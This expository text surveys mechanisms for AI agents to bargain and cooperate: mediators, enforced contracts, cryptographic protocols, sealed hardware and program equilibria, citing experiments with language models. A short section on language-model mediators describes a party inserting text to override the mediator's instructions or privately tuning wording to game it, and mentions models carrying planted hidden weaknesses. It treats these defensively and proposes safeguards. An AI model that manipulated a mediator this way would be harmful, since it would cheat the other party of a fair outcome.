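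No form of secrecy can hide what the outcome reveals. If A reported 0.3 and the agents traded at the midpoint of their reports, 0.55, A can work out that B reported 0.8. With a fixed price of ½, A would learn only that B's value was higher than ½. Agents that expect to bargain again may therefore prefer a rule whose results reveal less, even if it sometimes misses a worthwhile trade.

### A mediator that only wants a deal

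Neutrality can also make a mediator less useful. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) considers a mediator that advises one side to concede because the other would rather fight than give way. This advice can prevent a war if the first side believes it. Kydd notes that Argentina presumably would not have started the Falklands crisis if it had known that Britain would fight. But a mediator that cares only about avoiding war has a strong incentive to give the same warning when it is false, as Kydd writes in a passage quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?* (2002).

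For example, suppose A is selling B a licence and can ask for either 8 or 5. B is flexible with probability ¾ and firm with probability ¼. A firm buyer will pay 5 but never 8. A flexible buyer will always pay 5 and will pay 8 with probability 0.9. Without advice, A asks for 8, because its expected revenue is 0.75 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.4, compared with a certain 5 from asking for 5. The talks then fail 32.5% of the time.

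Suppose a mediator knows which kind of buyer B is. If it told A the truth, A would ask firm buyers for 5 and flexible buyers for 8. A would earn 6.65 on average, and the talks would fail only 7.5% of the time. But a mediator that only wants a deal would always claim that B is firm, because the talks never fail at a price of 5. A can foresee this, so it ignores the mediator and asks for 8. The talks then fail 32.5% of the time, as often as they would without a mediator.

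A mediator on A's side would do better. Suppose it values A's revenue as much as A does, and also values any deal at k. When B is flexible, telling the truth is worth 0.9(8 + k) to the mediator and lying is worth 5 + k, so it tells the truth if k is at most 22. A can therefore believe its recommendation to concede, even if the mediator cares much more about reaching a deal than about A's revenue. However, B may not want to share confidential information with a mediator that favours A.

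A neutral mediator can also be believable if it commits to a rule before it learns anything. For instance, it could commit to recommending a price of 5 whenever B is firm and three-quarters of the time when B is flexible. When A receives this recommendation, the chance that B is firm is 31%. Asking for 8 would then earn A about 4.98 on average, slightly less than following the recommendation. The talks fail less than 2% of the time, which is less often than with a mediator that always reveals the truth. A earns 5.41 on average, so it is no worse off for listening to the mediator.

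In a 2015 model of conflict between two states, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani found that a mediator that can only make recommendations can be as effective as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. It does this by collecting confidential reports from both sides and avoiding revealing to a strong side that its opponent is weak. This is consistent with Kydd's argument because their mediator is committed to a rule for making recommendations, while Kydd's can say whatever suits it once it knows the facts. A real mediator would need to show that it had followed its rule, which is difficult when the rule is partly random, since any single recommendation could have come from following it.

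### Language models as mediators

The mediators described so far apply fixed rules to numbers or simple messages. A language model could instead read each side's position in ordinary language, including its conditions and exceptions, and suggest a trade that neither side had considered. But its rule is not written down, so the agents can't prove in advance that honest reporting is best for them or that the model will treat them equally.

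When the mediator is a language model, the wording of anything an agent submits may influence its judgement. If A and B instead use the Nash formula to divide machine time, B can lie about its numbers, but its wording won't affect the result. With a language model, B could exaggerate its urgency, present its demand as an established norm, or include text meant to override the mediator's instructions. If B has access to the same model, it can also test thousands of versions in private and submit the one that gets the best result.

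An agent built on the same model as the mediator might have an advantage even if it doesn't try to manipulate the outcome. If the mediator chooses the compromise that seems most natural to it, that compromise may also seem natural to the agent from its family. Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinate better within their own family, but this is only indirect evidence because the models were choosing items from lists, not settling disputes.

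One simple safeguard is to have the mediator judge the same dispute twice, swapping the agents' names and the order of their cases the second time. If A gets 5.4 hours when its case comes first and 4.6 when it comes second, the difference measures the effect of order, and averaging the two results removes it. The agents can also let the mediator propose deals but use a fixed formula to choose among them. If either agent can reject the result, the worst a manipulated mediator can do is leave them without a deal, as long as it doesn't leak their bargaining positions.

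*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a related job, writing and enforcing agreements. In one simulation, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. The agents propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then turns the winning rule into a program that limits how much each agent can catch.

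Enforcement sometimes made bad agreements worse. The agents often set catch limits far below what the lake could support. When all five were selfish, they achieved 65% of the possible catch with enforced contracts and 84% with no contract. In rounds where an existing contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it only 12.2% of the time.

The program may also differ from what the agents agreed. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, though they thought the models seemed good at the task. One program they published contains an error. The agents had agreed that anyone who exceeded the limit would forfeit its catch for the next two months. The program sets a counter to 2 but subtracts 1 at the end of the same month, so the penalty lasts only one month unless the agent breaks the rule again. An agent that read the code would know that the penalty was lighter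 than the others believed.

### Contracts that miss what matters

Even an honest enforcer can act only on what it can observe. For example, if it can't tell good data from useless data, both agents can satisfy a contract to share data by sending useless files.

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns this problem. They divide the possible situations into groups, and a contract can tell which group the agents are in but not which situation within the group. Let W* be the highest total payoff possible in a situation, and W_M the highest total payoff in any Nash equilibrium under contract M. The "cooperation gap" is the average difference:

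Δ(M) = E[W* − W_M]

The theorem states that this gap is greater than zero for every available contract, under an assumption called strict incontractibility. The assumption is that every such contract leaves a positive probability of situations in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium.

That assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some situations, the agents must lose something in those situations, so the average loss must be positive. The theorem therefore does not show that contracts generally fail. A contract whose terms can't vary with the situation doesn't necessarily cause a loss, either. Suppose both agents gain from using format X on some days and format Y on others, and both can see which kind of day it is. Such a contract does no harm if it leaves the choice to the agents, because each already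 wants to match the other on the better format.

The conditions that Huang and colleagues give for the assumption to hold are more informative. One is that an agent can gain by defecting without changing any of the evidence the enforcer sees. Any payment under the contract is then the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so it cannot remove the incentive to defect. Another is that the maximum penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a maximum penalty of ½ would be too small.

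Economists disagree about how serious such limits are. Huang and colleagues cite a 1999 argument by Maskin and Tirole that contracts need not describe every situation if the parties can predict the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Critics of this argument reply that real parties have limited foresight and often can't rule out renegotiation.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues gave five language models versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in which each player also chose a high or low level of effort. An enforced contract could change or penalise the players' main actions, but it could not observe their effort. The payoffs followed a formula. With one set of numbers that fits it, the players face this choice once a contract has made both cooperate:

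| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Mutual high effort gives the highest total but is not an equilibrium, since either player can gain 2 by making less effort. The table below shows how often the models reached the outcome with the highest total, averaged over the five models:

| Game and instructions | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
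|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, told to be selfish | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no such instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, told to help the group | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, told to be selfish | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Stag hunt, no such instruction | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Stag hunt, told to help the group | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents did far worse than agents told to help the group. When the games did not involve effort, the difference shrank to 16 percentage points in each and was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that hidden effort caused most of the remaining failures.

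However, these percentages exaggerate how much the agents lost. In the example above, if one player makes high effort and the other low effort, the total is 19 instead of 20. That outcome is an equilibrium and loses only 5% of the possible total, but it counts as a complete failure in the table. The selfish agents with enforced contracts received payoffs 63% as large as those of group-minded agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as large in the stag hunt.

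In the middle rows, models that had no instruction to be selfish usually reached the best outcome once they had an agreement, even when nobody enforced it. A sample prompt told them to honour their commitment, so this may show obedience to the prompt more than a general tendency to keep promises.

### Agents that care about the total

Huang and colleagues conclude that designers should make agents prosocial, meaning that they value other agents' payoffs as well as their own. In their model, such an agent maximises

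its own payoff + λ × the total payoff

where λ is zero for a selfish agent and larger for a more prosocial one. In the example with hidden effort, suppose B makes high effort. A gets 10 + 20λ from high effort and 12 + 19λ from low effort, so it prefers high effort if λ is more than 2. If both agents are this prosocial, mutual high effort becomes an equilibrium, even though no contract can observe it.

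In the fishing simulation, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fishing last about four months longer. The sustainable maximum was 600 tons over the year when the fish reliably doubled each month. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by only about 30 tons, and enforced contracts did not raise it.

These agents were prosocial because their instructions told them to maximise the group's total. Huang and colleagues also judged success by that total in the games and the fishing simulation, so the instruction nearly gave the agents the answer. The results show that models can follow such a goal when given one, but not that a developer could reliably train a model to have it, or that the model would keep it when its principal wanted something else.

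Few of the models seemed prosocial without such instructions. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' choices in the simpler games without contracts. Their estimate was about 4 or more for GPT-4o, and at or near zero for the other four models, including two versions of GPT-5.4.

Like the utilitarian rule, the remedy depends on how each designer scales its agent's payoffs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce unfair outcomes. Unfairness did not arise in their experiments because the outcome with the highest total payoff was also fair to everyone.

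A more serious problem is that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. In the original prisoner's dilemma, an agent with λ = 2 cooperates even against a defector, because 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 is more than 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Its principal gets 0 and the defector's principal gets 3. If both agents are prosocial, each principal gets 2, and if both are selfish, each gets 1. The principals therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose which kind of agent to deploy.

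Huang and colleagues note that when several agents share a resource, a single selfish one can cause it to collapse, and that the selfish agent gains more than the others when it is the only one exploiting them. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and cooperate only with those they can verify are prosocial. In their experiments, a selfish agent's prompt differed from a prosocial agent's by a single line, which a principal could change after the inspection.

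## Replacing the mediator with protocols or sealed hardware

If A and B cannot find a mediator they both trust, they may be able to do its job themselves. Suppose the mediator would only exchange messages with the agents and recommend actions. With its help, the agents reach an equilibrium that assigns a probability to each combination of actions, given their private information. To replace the mediator, the agents would need a procedure that produces the same probabilities when they talk only to each other, and that no agent gains by departing from.

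Talk cannot replace a mediator that acts for the agents or enforces payments, since it leaves defection dominant in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Tossing a coin by message

Cryptographers study a closely related problem, secure multiparty computation, in which no agent should learn more about the others' inputs than its own result implies. A coin toss is the simplest case, because it has no inputs. In the format game, A and B could toss a coin as follows:

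1. A secretly picks 0 or 1 at random and sends B a cryptographic commitment to it, like the sealed bids in the two-round auction.
2. B picks 0 or 1 at random and announces it.
3. A opens its commitment.
4. If the numbers match, both agents use language. Otherwise, both use structured messages.

B has to choose before seeing A's number, and A cannot change its number after seeing B's. The toss is therefore fair if both finish it and at least one of them picks at random. But A knows the result after step 2, while B must wait until step 3. If A has lost, it can go silent and blame a bad connection. If they then toss again, A's chance of getting language rises from ½ to ¾, so A expects 4.5 and B expects 3.5, instead of 4 each.

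The agents could agree to use structured messages whenever A fails to open its commitment. A then gains nothing by quitting, but only because B knows which format A prefers. If A secretly preferred structured messages, it could get them every time by going silent whenever the toss favoured language. Cleve proved in 1986 that if a toss between two agents has a fixed number of turns, at least one of them can always bias it in some direction.

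Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013) explain in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* that the problem disappears if the agents can send their numbers at the same moment. Neither agent then sees the other's number before sending its own, and if one sends nothing, the other's number alone determines the result. On an ordinary network, however, an agent can often wait to read the other's message before sending its own.

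### Private recommendations without a mediator

In the server game, a public coin toss cannot match the mediator's secret recommendations, which gave each agent an average of 5. Wang and colleagues prove that without cryptography, two agents who can send simultaneous messages can securely produce only a shared lottery followed by independent choices. A lottery over the game's equilibria gives the agents at most 9⅓ in total, compared with 10 under the mediator. If the agents must take turns sending messages, they cannot securely run even the shared lottery.

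Encryption removes this limit. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin published a method for two agents in 2000. In outline, it works like this for the server game, where the mediator chose among three pairs of recommendations with equal probability:

1. A lists the three pairs in a random order and encrypts each recommendation with its own key.
2. B picks one pair without knowing what it contains. It disguises the encrypted recommendation for A, so that A cannot tell which pair it came from, and adds a secret number to the encrypted recommendation for itself. Some encryption schemes allow both changes without decryption.
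3. A decrypts the two items. The first is A's recommendation. The second looks like a random number, and A sends it to B.
4. B subtracts its secret number and reads its own recommendation.

Each agent also gives zero-knowledge proofs that it followed the steps. A learns its recommendation first, so it could again quit early. But B can respond by using the server heavily, which leaves A with at most 2. A therefore has no reason to quit, since by continuing it expects 4 if its recommendation is moderate use and 7 if it is heavy use.

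B's response is an example of a punishment strategy, which the remaining agents use to ensure that anyone who cheats gets less than they would have in the mediator's equilibrium. Punishment makes a mediator much easier to replace if the agents know one another's payoffs well enough to find a strategy that leaves the cheater worse off.

### How many agents it takes

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern extended the question to groups of n agents. Up to k of them may form a coalition to increase their payoffs, and up to t others may do anything. These t agents count as malicious, although they may just want something the others don't know about.

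Replacing a mediator does not make a fragile equilibrium robust, so the mediator's equilibrium must already withstand both coalitions that deviate for gain and malicious agents. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but a single malicious agent can leave and reduce the payoff of everyone who stays to 0.

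Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, bring together the conditions under which talk is enough. The last three columns of the table give the smallest group that meets each condition:

| What the agents have | n must exceed | One rational deviator | One malicious agent | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | 3k + 3t | 4 | 4 | 7 |
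| Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | 2k + 3t | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | 2k + 2t | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | k + 3t | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | k + t | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the agents can reproduce the mediator's equilibrium exactly, and in the first row they don't need to know one another's payoffs. The other rows give only an approximation, in which an agent may gain a small amount by cheating. The agents can make that amount as small as they like, but this may take more messages. If a group is too small for one of the first four rows, that row's tools will fail in some games, though they may still work in others.

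A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that shows which cryptographic key belongs to which agent, so everyone can check signatures. Suppose B must tell A and C which format to use. B tells A "language", but C tells A that B said "structured". Either B sent different messages or C is lying, and A cannot tell which. With signatures, C cannot forge a message from B, and two conflicting messages signed by B would prove that B is at fault. The directory therefore lowers the threshold from k + 3t to k + t. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the agents must then trust the directory instead of the mediator, but they think agents may find this easier.

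The directory also needs to detect false names. If one principal secretly controls four agents in a group of ten, those four can act as a coalition with k = 4. The group would need at least 13 agents to be safe against that coalition using private messages alone.

### Two agents

If the only danger is that one of two agents will cheat for its own gain, then k = 1 and t = 0. The threshold with cryptography is 1, so two agents are enough to come close to any equilibrium they could reach with a mediator. Without cryptography, two agents are too few to meet any of the thresholds in the table.

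The agents may have to exchange many messages. Abraham and colleagues prove that no single limit on the average length of the conversation works for all payoffs, even when the agents can punish each other. Without punishment, the conversation may also have to get longer as the agents reduce the possible gain from cheating. They can limit the gain from quitting early by revealing the result gradually, so that neither is ever much more certain of it than the other.

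If one of the two may be malicious, then k = 0 and t = 1, and the threshold with cryptography rises to 3. The proof that this threshold is necessary covers only groups of more than two, so it does not rule out two agents. With a public-key infrastructure, the threshold is 1, so two agents are enough. Abraham and colleagues also interpret Yao's 1982 work as showing that two agents can compute a joint result with approximate protection against a malicious partner, if certain mathematical problems are hard enough to solve.

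However, this protection covers only the computation. In the format game, a malicious B can complete the coin toss and then use the wrong format, leaving A with −2. An honest mediator could not have prevented that either.

### Larger groups and unreliable networks

Economists also reached the threshold of four agents, using a different method. Forges in 1990 and Bárány in 1992 showed that four or more agents can replace a mediator by talking to each other, as long as they don't coordinate their deviations. Bárány's result is for agents without private information, while Forges's method also handles private information.

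Ben-Porath later argued that three agents are enough if they can punish cheating. His conclusion was right for Nash equilibrium, but his protocol had a fixed number of rounds, and Abraham and colleagues prove that such protocols cannot work in general. In their counterexample, three agents each hold part of a secret, which is either 0 or 1. An agent's payoff is 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if it learns the secret and someone else doesn't, and −3 if it doesn't learn the secret. If the agents know which round is the last, one of them can gain by withholding its final message, because the others have no time left to punish it.

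A random number of rounds can solve this. Suppose each round has probability p of revealing the secret, and an agent has to send its message before it knows whether this is the round. If it withholds the message in the right round, it gets 2. In any other round, the others notice and stop talking, so the agent has to guess the secret. That is worth at most ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −½. Withholding pays only if

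2p − ½(1 − p) > 1

or p > 0.6. A protocol with a lower p therefore removes the incentive to cheat, but the agents can't know in advance how long it will take.

Nash equilibrium can also depend on empty threats. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that more than 3k agents are enough to replace the mediator when up to k of them may deviate together, even if the equilibrium must exclude such threats. For a single deviator this means four agents, while an earlier proof by Gerardi required five. The new proof gives each coalition "paranoid" beliefs: if its members notice something wrong, they assume that the other agents have lied only to them and are still honest with one another. The coalition then expects the others to carry out the plan whatever the coalition does, so it has no reason to abandon its own part.

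These results assume that messages arrive on time. On the internet, an agent may not know whether another has gone silent or its message is late. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, find that with unlimited delays, more than 4k + 4t agents are enough to replace a mediator without knowing one another's payoffs. If the agents accept a small error, more than 3k + 3t are enough, as when there are no delays. Agents can also leave instructions, like a will, for an executor to punish the others if the conversation never ends, but this requires trusting the executor.

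*Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to produce irrational probabilities, such as 1/√2. Earlier methods draw one item at random from a finite list, so they can produce only rational probabilities, such as ⅔. In Wang's method for five or more agents, three agents prepare encrypted tables of recommendations, and two others look up the entries using random numbers that everyone helps generate. Wang claims that the conversation takes a finite number of rounds, but one step repeats whenever the draw lands on a dummy entry, so no fixed number is always enough. The practical benefit is small, because a rational probability can come as close to 1/√2 as the agents like. If one of the three agents that know the tables colluded with one of the two that know the draw, they could work out everyone's recommendation.

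### A language model in a sealed processor

To use secure multiparty computation, agents have to express their rule as a circuit of simple logical steps, and the cost grows with the size of the circuit. That works for the Nash formula, but not for judging whether an exception in one contract conflicts with a promise in another. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose having a machine-learning model do such tasks in a closed environment. The environment could run inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor. If A and B wanted a language model to divide their ten machine hours, the process could work as follows:

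1. They agree on the model, its instructions, the form of their inputs and the answers it may give. For example, the answer could be a whole number of hours for A from 0 to 10, or "no deal".
2. The operator loads the program. The processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what it is running, and both agents check it.
3. Each agent encrypts its position so that only the sealed program can read it.
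4. The model reads both positions and chooses an answer. A separate filter blocks anything outside the agreed list.
5. The program sends the answer to both agents, deletes their positions and resets the model, so that nothing carries over to the next case.

A run with only 12 possible answers can reveal very little, but repeated runs can reveal more. In another example from Shumailov and colleagues, research groups submit lists of their projects and learn only whether they are competing. A group could submit a list containing one invented project to find out whether a rival was working on it, then try again with another. Since the model keeps no memory of earlier runs, something outside it has to limit the number of attempts.

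The model must also be accurate enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check 1,000 small coloured networks for connected points of the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It wrote correct programs for the task more often than it gave correct answers, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, an ordinary program is safer when the agents can write down the rule. The model could interpret their positions and leave the arithmetic to a fixed formula.

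*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a similar design in which several parties can check evidence of what the model did. The design adds components to protect sensitive inputs, because sealed hardware does not stop a model from repeating a secret in its answer.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies sealed hardware to an old problem in bargaining over inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but after seeing it may use it without paying. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. An inventor who expects the investor to take the idea keeps it secret and gets 40, while the investor gets nothing.

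Instead, the investor and the inventor can each send an agent into a sealed environment. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either refuses, it deletes everything. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the price is 70, so each side gains 30.

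A zero-knowledge proof of the invention's properties would reveal less, but the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and asks for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. The proof is valid, but the product turns out to be an elephant. Inside the sealed environment, the buyer's agent can examine the whole product.

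The agents may make mistakes, but the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low, and the budget limits the investor's loss if its agent offers too much. The investor can also use the budget to push the price down. With a budget of 45, its agent cannot pay 70, and the inventor does better by accepting 45 than by earning 40 alone. The investor then gains 55 instead of 30, although it loses any deal with an inventor who could earn more than 45 alone. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that inventors could respond by revealing only part of the idea, or by requiring the investor to disclose its budget first.

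An agent also needs good evidence that it is inside a sealed environment before it reveals a secret. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies how language-model agents respond to such evidence, which is a separate issue from whether the seal works.

### Who the agents still have to trust

The agents still depend on the processor's maker, because an attestation is worthless if someone else can forge the maker's signature. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can also extract secrets by measuring a processor's timing, power use or electromagnetic signals, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend extra protection against anyone with physical access to the machine. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues also reported that the sealed modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which run large models, did not keep data in memory confidential or guarantee its deletion. Operators had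 to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses.

A seal may therefore be safe only for secrets below a certain value. Suppose a provider that breaks its own seal has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case it gains nothing from the secret and pays a penalty of 900. Stealing a secret worth v brings it 0.9v on average and costs it an average of 90 in penalties, so theft is profitable if the secret is worth more than 100. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers. If theft takes two providers, which share the proceeds and both pay the penalty if either is caught, it is profitable only if the secret is worth more than about 420, assuming their chances of being caught are independent. An inventor with a more valuable secret can reveal only part of it.

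The agents must also trust the model. An attestation shows which model is running, but not whether its judgements are fair or whether someone has planted a hidden weakness in it. To check the model fully, the agents need access to it and all the surrounding code, which rules out most proprietary systems. That access also makes the model easier to manipulate.

Early quitting is possible here too. The operator cannot read the encrypted answers, but it may control the network that carries them, so it could deliver A's answer and block B's. Sending the answers through an independent channel as well would make this harder.

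### False inputs and broken promises

Protocols and sealed hardware apply the agreed rule to whatever the agents submit, so B could still gain under the equal-gains rule by understating what an hour is worth to it. The agents need either an incentive-compatible rule, such as a fixed price, or inputs that someone else has verified. In the sale of the invention, the investor's agent can inspect the idea but may be unable to check what the inventor could earn alone. If the inventor could earn 40 but convincingly claims 60, the Nash price rises from 70 to 80.

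Neither method ensures that the agents keep the deal. The sealed program can exchange the idea for money because it controls both and can release them together. If it held the only access key to the machine, it could also enforce the division of machine hours by switching access from A to B at the agreed time. But if A has promised to clean B's data next month, the program has nothing to release. It could hold a deposit from A until then, but someone would still have to judge whether A had done the work properly.

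## Agents that can read each other's programs

A promise needs no outside enforcer if it is written into a program that the other side can read and that nobody can change before the program acts. In a program game, each principal submits a program that receives the text of the other's program as input and then chooses an action. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs, one per principal, in which no principal can gain by changing only its own program.

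### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

If A submits this program, B gets 2 by submitting the same one. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so neither principal gains by switching. The payoffs are the same as when the agents could delegate to a mediator, but here they don't need one. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

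The program is fragile because it compares texts rather than behaviour. If B's developer adds a comma to a comment, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each principal gets 1. The developers therefore have to agree on every character in advance.

### Simulation and proof

A's program could instead run B's program and copy its action. But if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a remedy that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action.

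Suppose both programs use ε = 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating the other program, so a chain contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one it simulated, so both agents always cooperate. If B instead submits a program that always defects, A's program defects 95% of the time and B averages 1.1 instead of 2. With these payoffs, B cannot gain by switching to any other program as long as ε is at most ½ and B's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality.

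Copying a simulated action works like tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with each simulation taking the place of the previous round. With three agents, each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.05, each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Raising ε above ½ would prevent this, but the program would then more than half the time cooperate without simulating anyone.

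A program can also search for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. Two such programs cooperate with each other. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The proof system the programs use can show this, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can show that S is true if provable can also prove S. Each program therefore finds a proof and cooperates. This argument assumes that the programs can search for as long as they need, but Critch published a version for programs with limited resources in 2019.

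These designs do not depend on matching text, and they are compatible with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that if one principal submits the simulating program and the other submits a program that searches for proofs, both programs cooperate and neither principal can gain by switching programs.

### Too many equilibria

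Programs that can read each other can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a folk theorem for commitments that depend on one another. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises such results as showing that an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself.

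In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. In one equilibrium, B always cooperates and A defects half the time, which gives A 2.5 and B 1. B can't gain by switching to another program, because A's program would then always defect, leaving B with at most 1. In the machine example, every division of the ten hours is an equilibrium, including those that leave hours idle.

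The agents therefore still have to choose among deals. In the format game, if A's program accepts only language and B's accepts only structured messages, each principal still gets −2.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for agreements that help without settling who gets what. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send an army or only the country's leader. If both send armies to claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The countries could tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but a clash would be harmless.

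The same idea can be applied to two agents in a business dispute. Suppose A and B both claim a contract, and each can insist on its claim or yield. If both insist, they go to court at great cost. The payoffs are those of the game of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The principals agree beforehand that if both agents insist, an arbitrator will decide the case, leaving each side with −2 instead of −9. They also tell their agents to keep valuing a clash at −9. The agents still face the same payoffs, so they should make the same choices. Three of the four outcomes stay the same for the principals, and the fourth is better for both.

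Each principal should therefore accept the agreement whatever it expects its opponent to do. If A's principal is sure that B will yield, it expects 5 with or without the agreement, so it would reject a fixed deal worth 3 to each side. If B's principal is equally sure that A will yield, no fixed deal can satisfy both, because the total is never more than 6. The arbitration agreement can satisfy both because each principal still expects 5 under it. It is a safe Pareto improvement, since neither side can end up worse off however the agents would have bargained.

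The agreement must bind both principals, because B could exploit A if only A gave up the option of going to court. Each instruction must therefore apply only if the other side has given a matching one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that can read each other can implement this as a program equilibrium.

The argument also assumes that agents play equivalent games in equivalent ways. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, states this assumption for games in which no action is always worse than another. Two such games are equivalent if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. The assumption is plausible for agents that reason only from payoffs, but more doubtful for agents that coordinate through focal points, because renaming an action can change which outcome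 stands out.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to someone who must choose a game for others to play. A platform could sometimes show that one set of rules is better for everyone than another without predicting which equilibrium the agents would reach under either.

### When cheaper conflict changes the demands

The agreement can leave both agents worse off if they base their choices on what they would actually lose in arbitration. In the original dispute, there is an equilibrium in which each agent insists with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 2.67. If each agent loses only 2 in a clash, they have less reason to yield, and in the corresponding equilibrium each insists with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of only 2.20. The increase in clashes outweighs the smaller loss from each one.

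| Arrangement | Payoff from a clash | Chance that each agent insists | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | −9 | 1/6 | 2.67 |
| Arbitration, with agents valuing a clash at −9 | −2 | 1/6 | 2.86 |
| Arbitration, with agents valuing a clash at −2 | −2 | 2/5 | 2.20 |
| Every payoff moved halfway to 5 | −2 | 1/6 | 3.83 |

The last row comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, who keep the demands the same without telling agents to value anything falsely. Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so a clash is worth −2, but the rewards for yielding also rise. The agents' incentives stay in proportion, so their choices don't change.

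The extra value in this example comes from another option B has, which is to concede completely. This gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it unprompted, because yielding is always better for B. But the combined payoff of 8 is larger than in any other outcome, and A can share the gain. The agents first play a "token game", in which they choose between labels that have no effect by themselves. If A's label means "insist" and B's means "yield", B concedes and A pays it 3, for payoffs of (5, 3). If both choose "insist", they go to court with probability 5/12 and otherwise both yield, for an average payoff of −2 each.

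If no such option exists, the agents can sell a bet to an outsider. In the original dispute, the agents' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except a clash, where they total −18. The agents promise that if their labels clash, they will still choose an outcome worth 6 and pay 24 to whoever holds the bet. That leaves them with −9 each, so they have as much reason to avoid a clash as before. An outsider who expects a clash one time in 36 should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, for the bet. If the agents sell it at that price and split the money, they average 3 each, or 6 together, which is the highest possible total.

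The agents must be able to pay the 24, and the buyer must have no influence over their choices. They must not make other commitments before the sale, because commitments that make a clash more likely could raise the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price hidden until play is over, so that it does not change what the agents believe about each other.

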